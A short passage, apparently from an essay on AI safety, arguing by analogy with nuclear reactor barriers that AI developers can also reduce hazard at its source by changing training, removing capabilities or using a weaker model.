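Finally, AI developers may be able to reduce the hazard itself by changing how they train a model, removing some of its abilities or using a weaker one. Reactor operators depend on barriers partly because they cannot make their fuel less radioactive, so their practice gives AI developers little reason to neglect the model.
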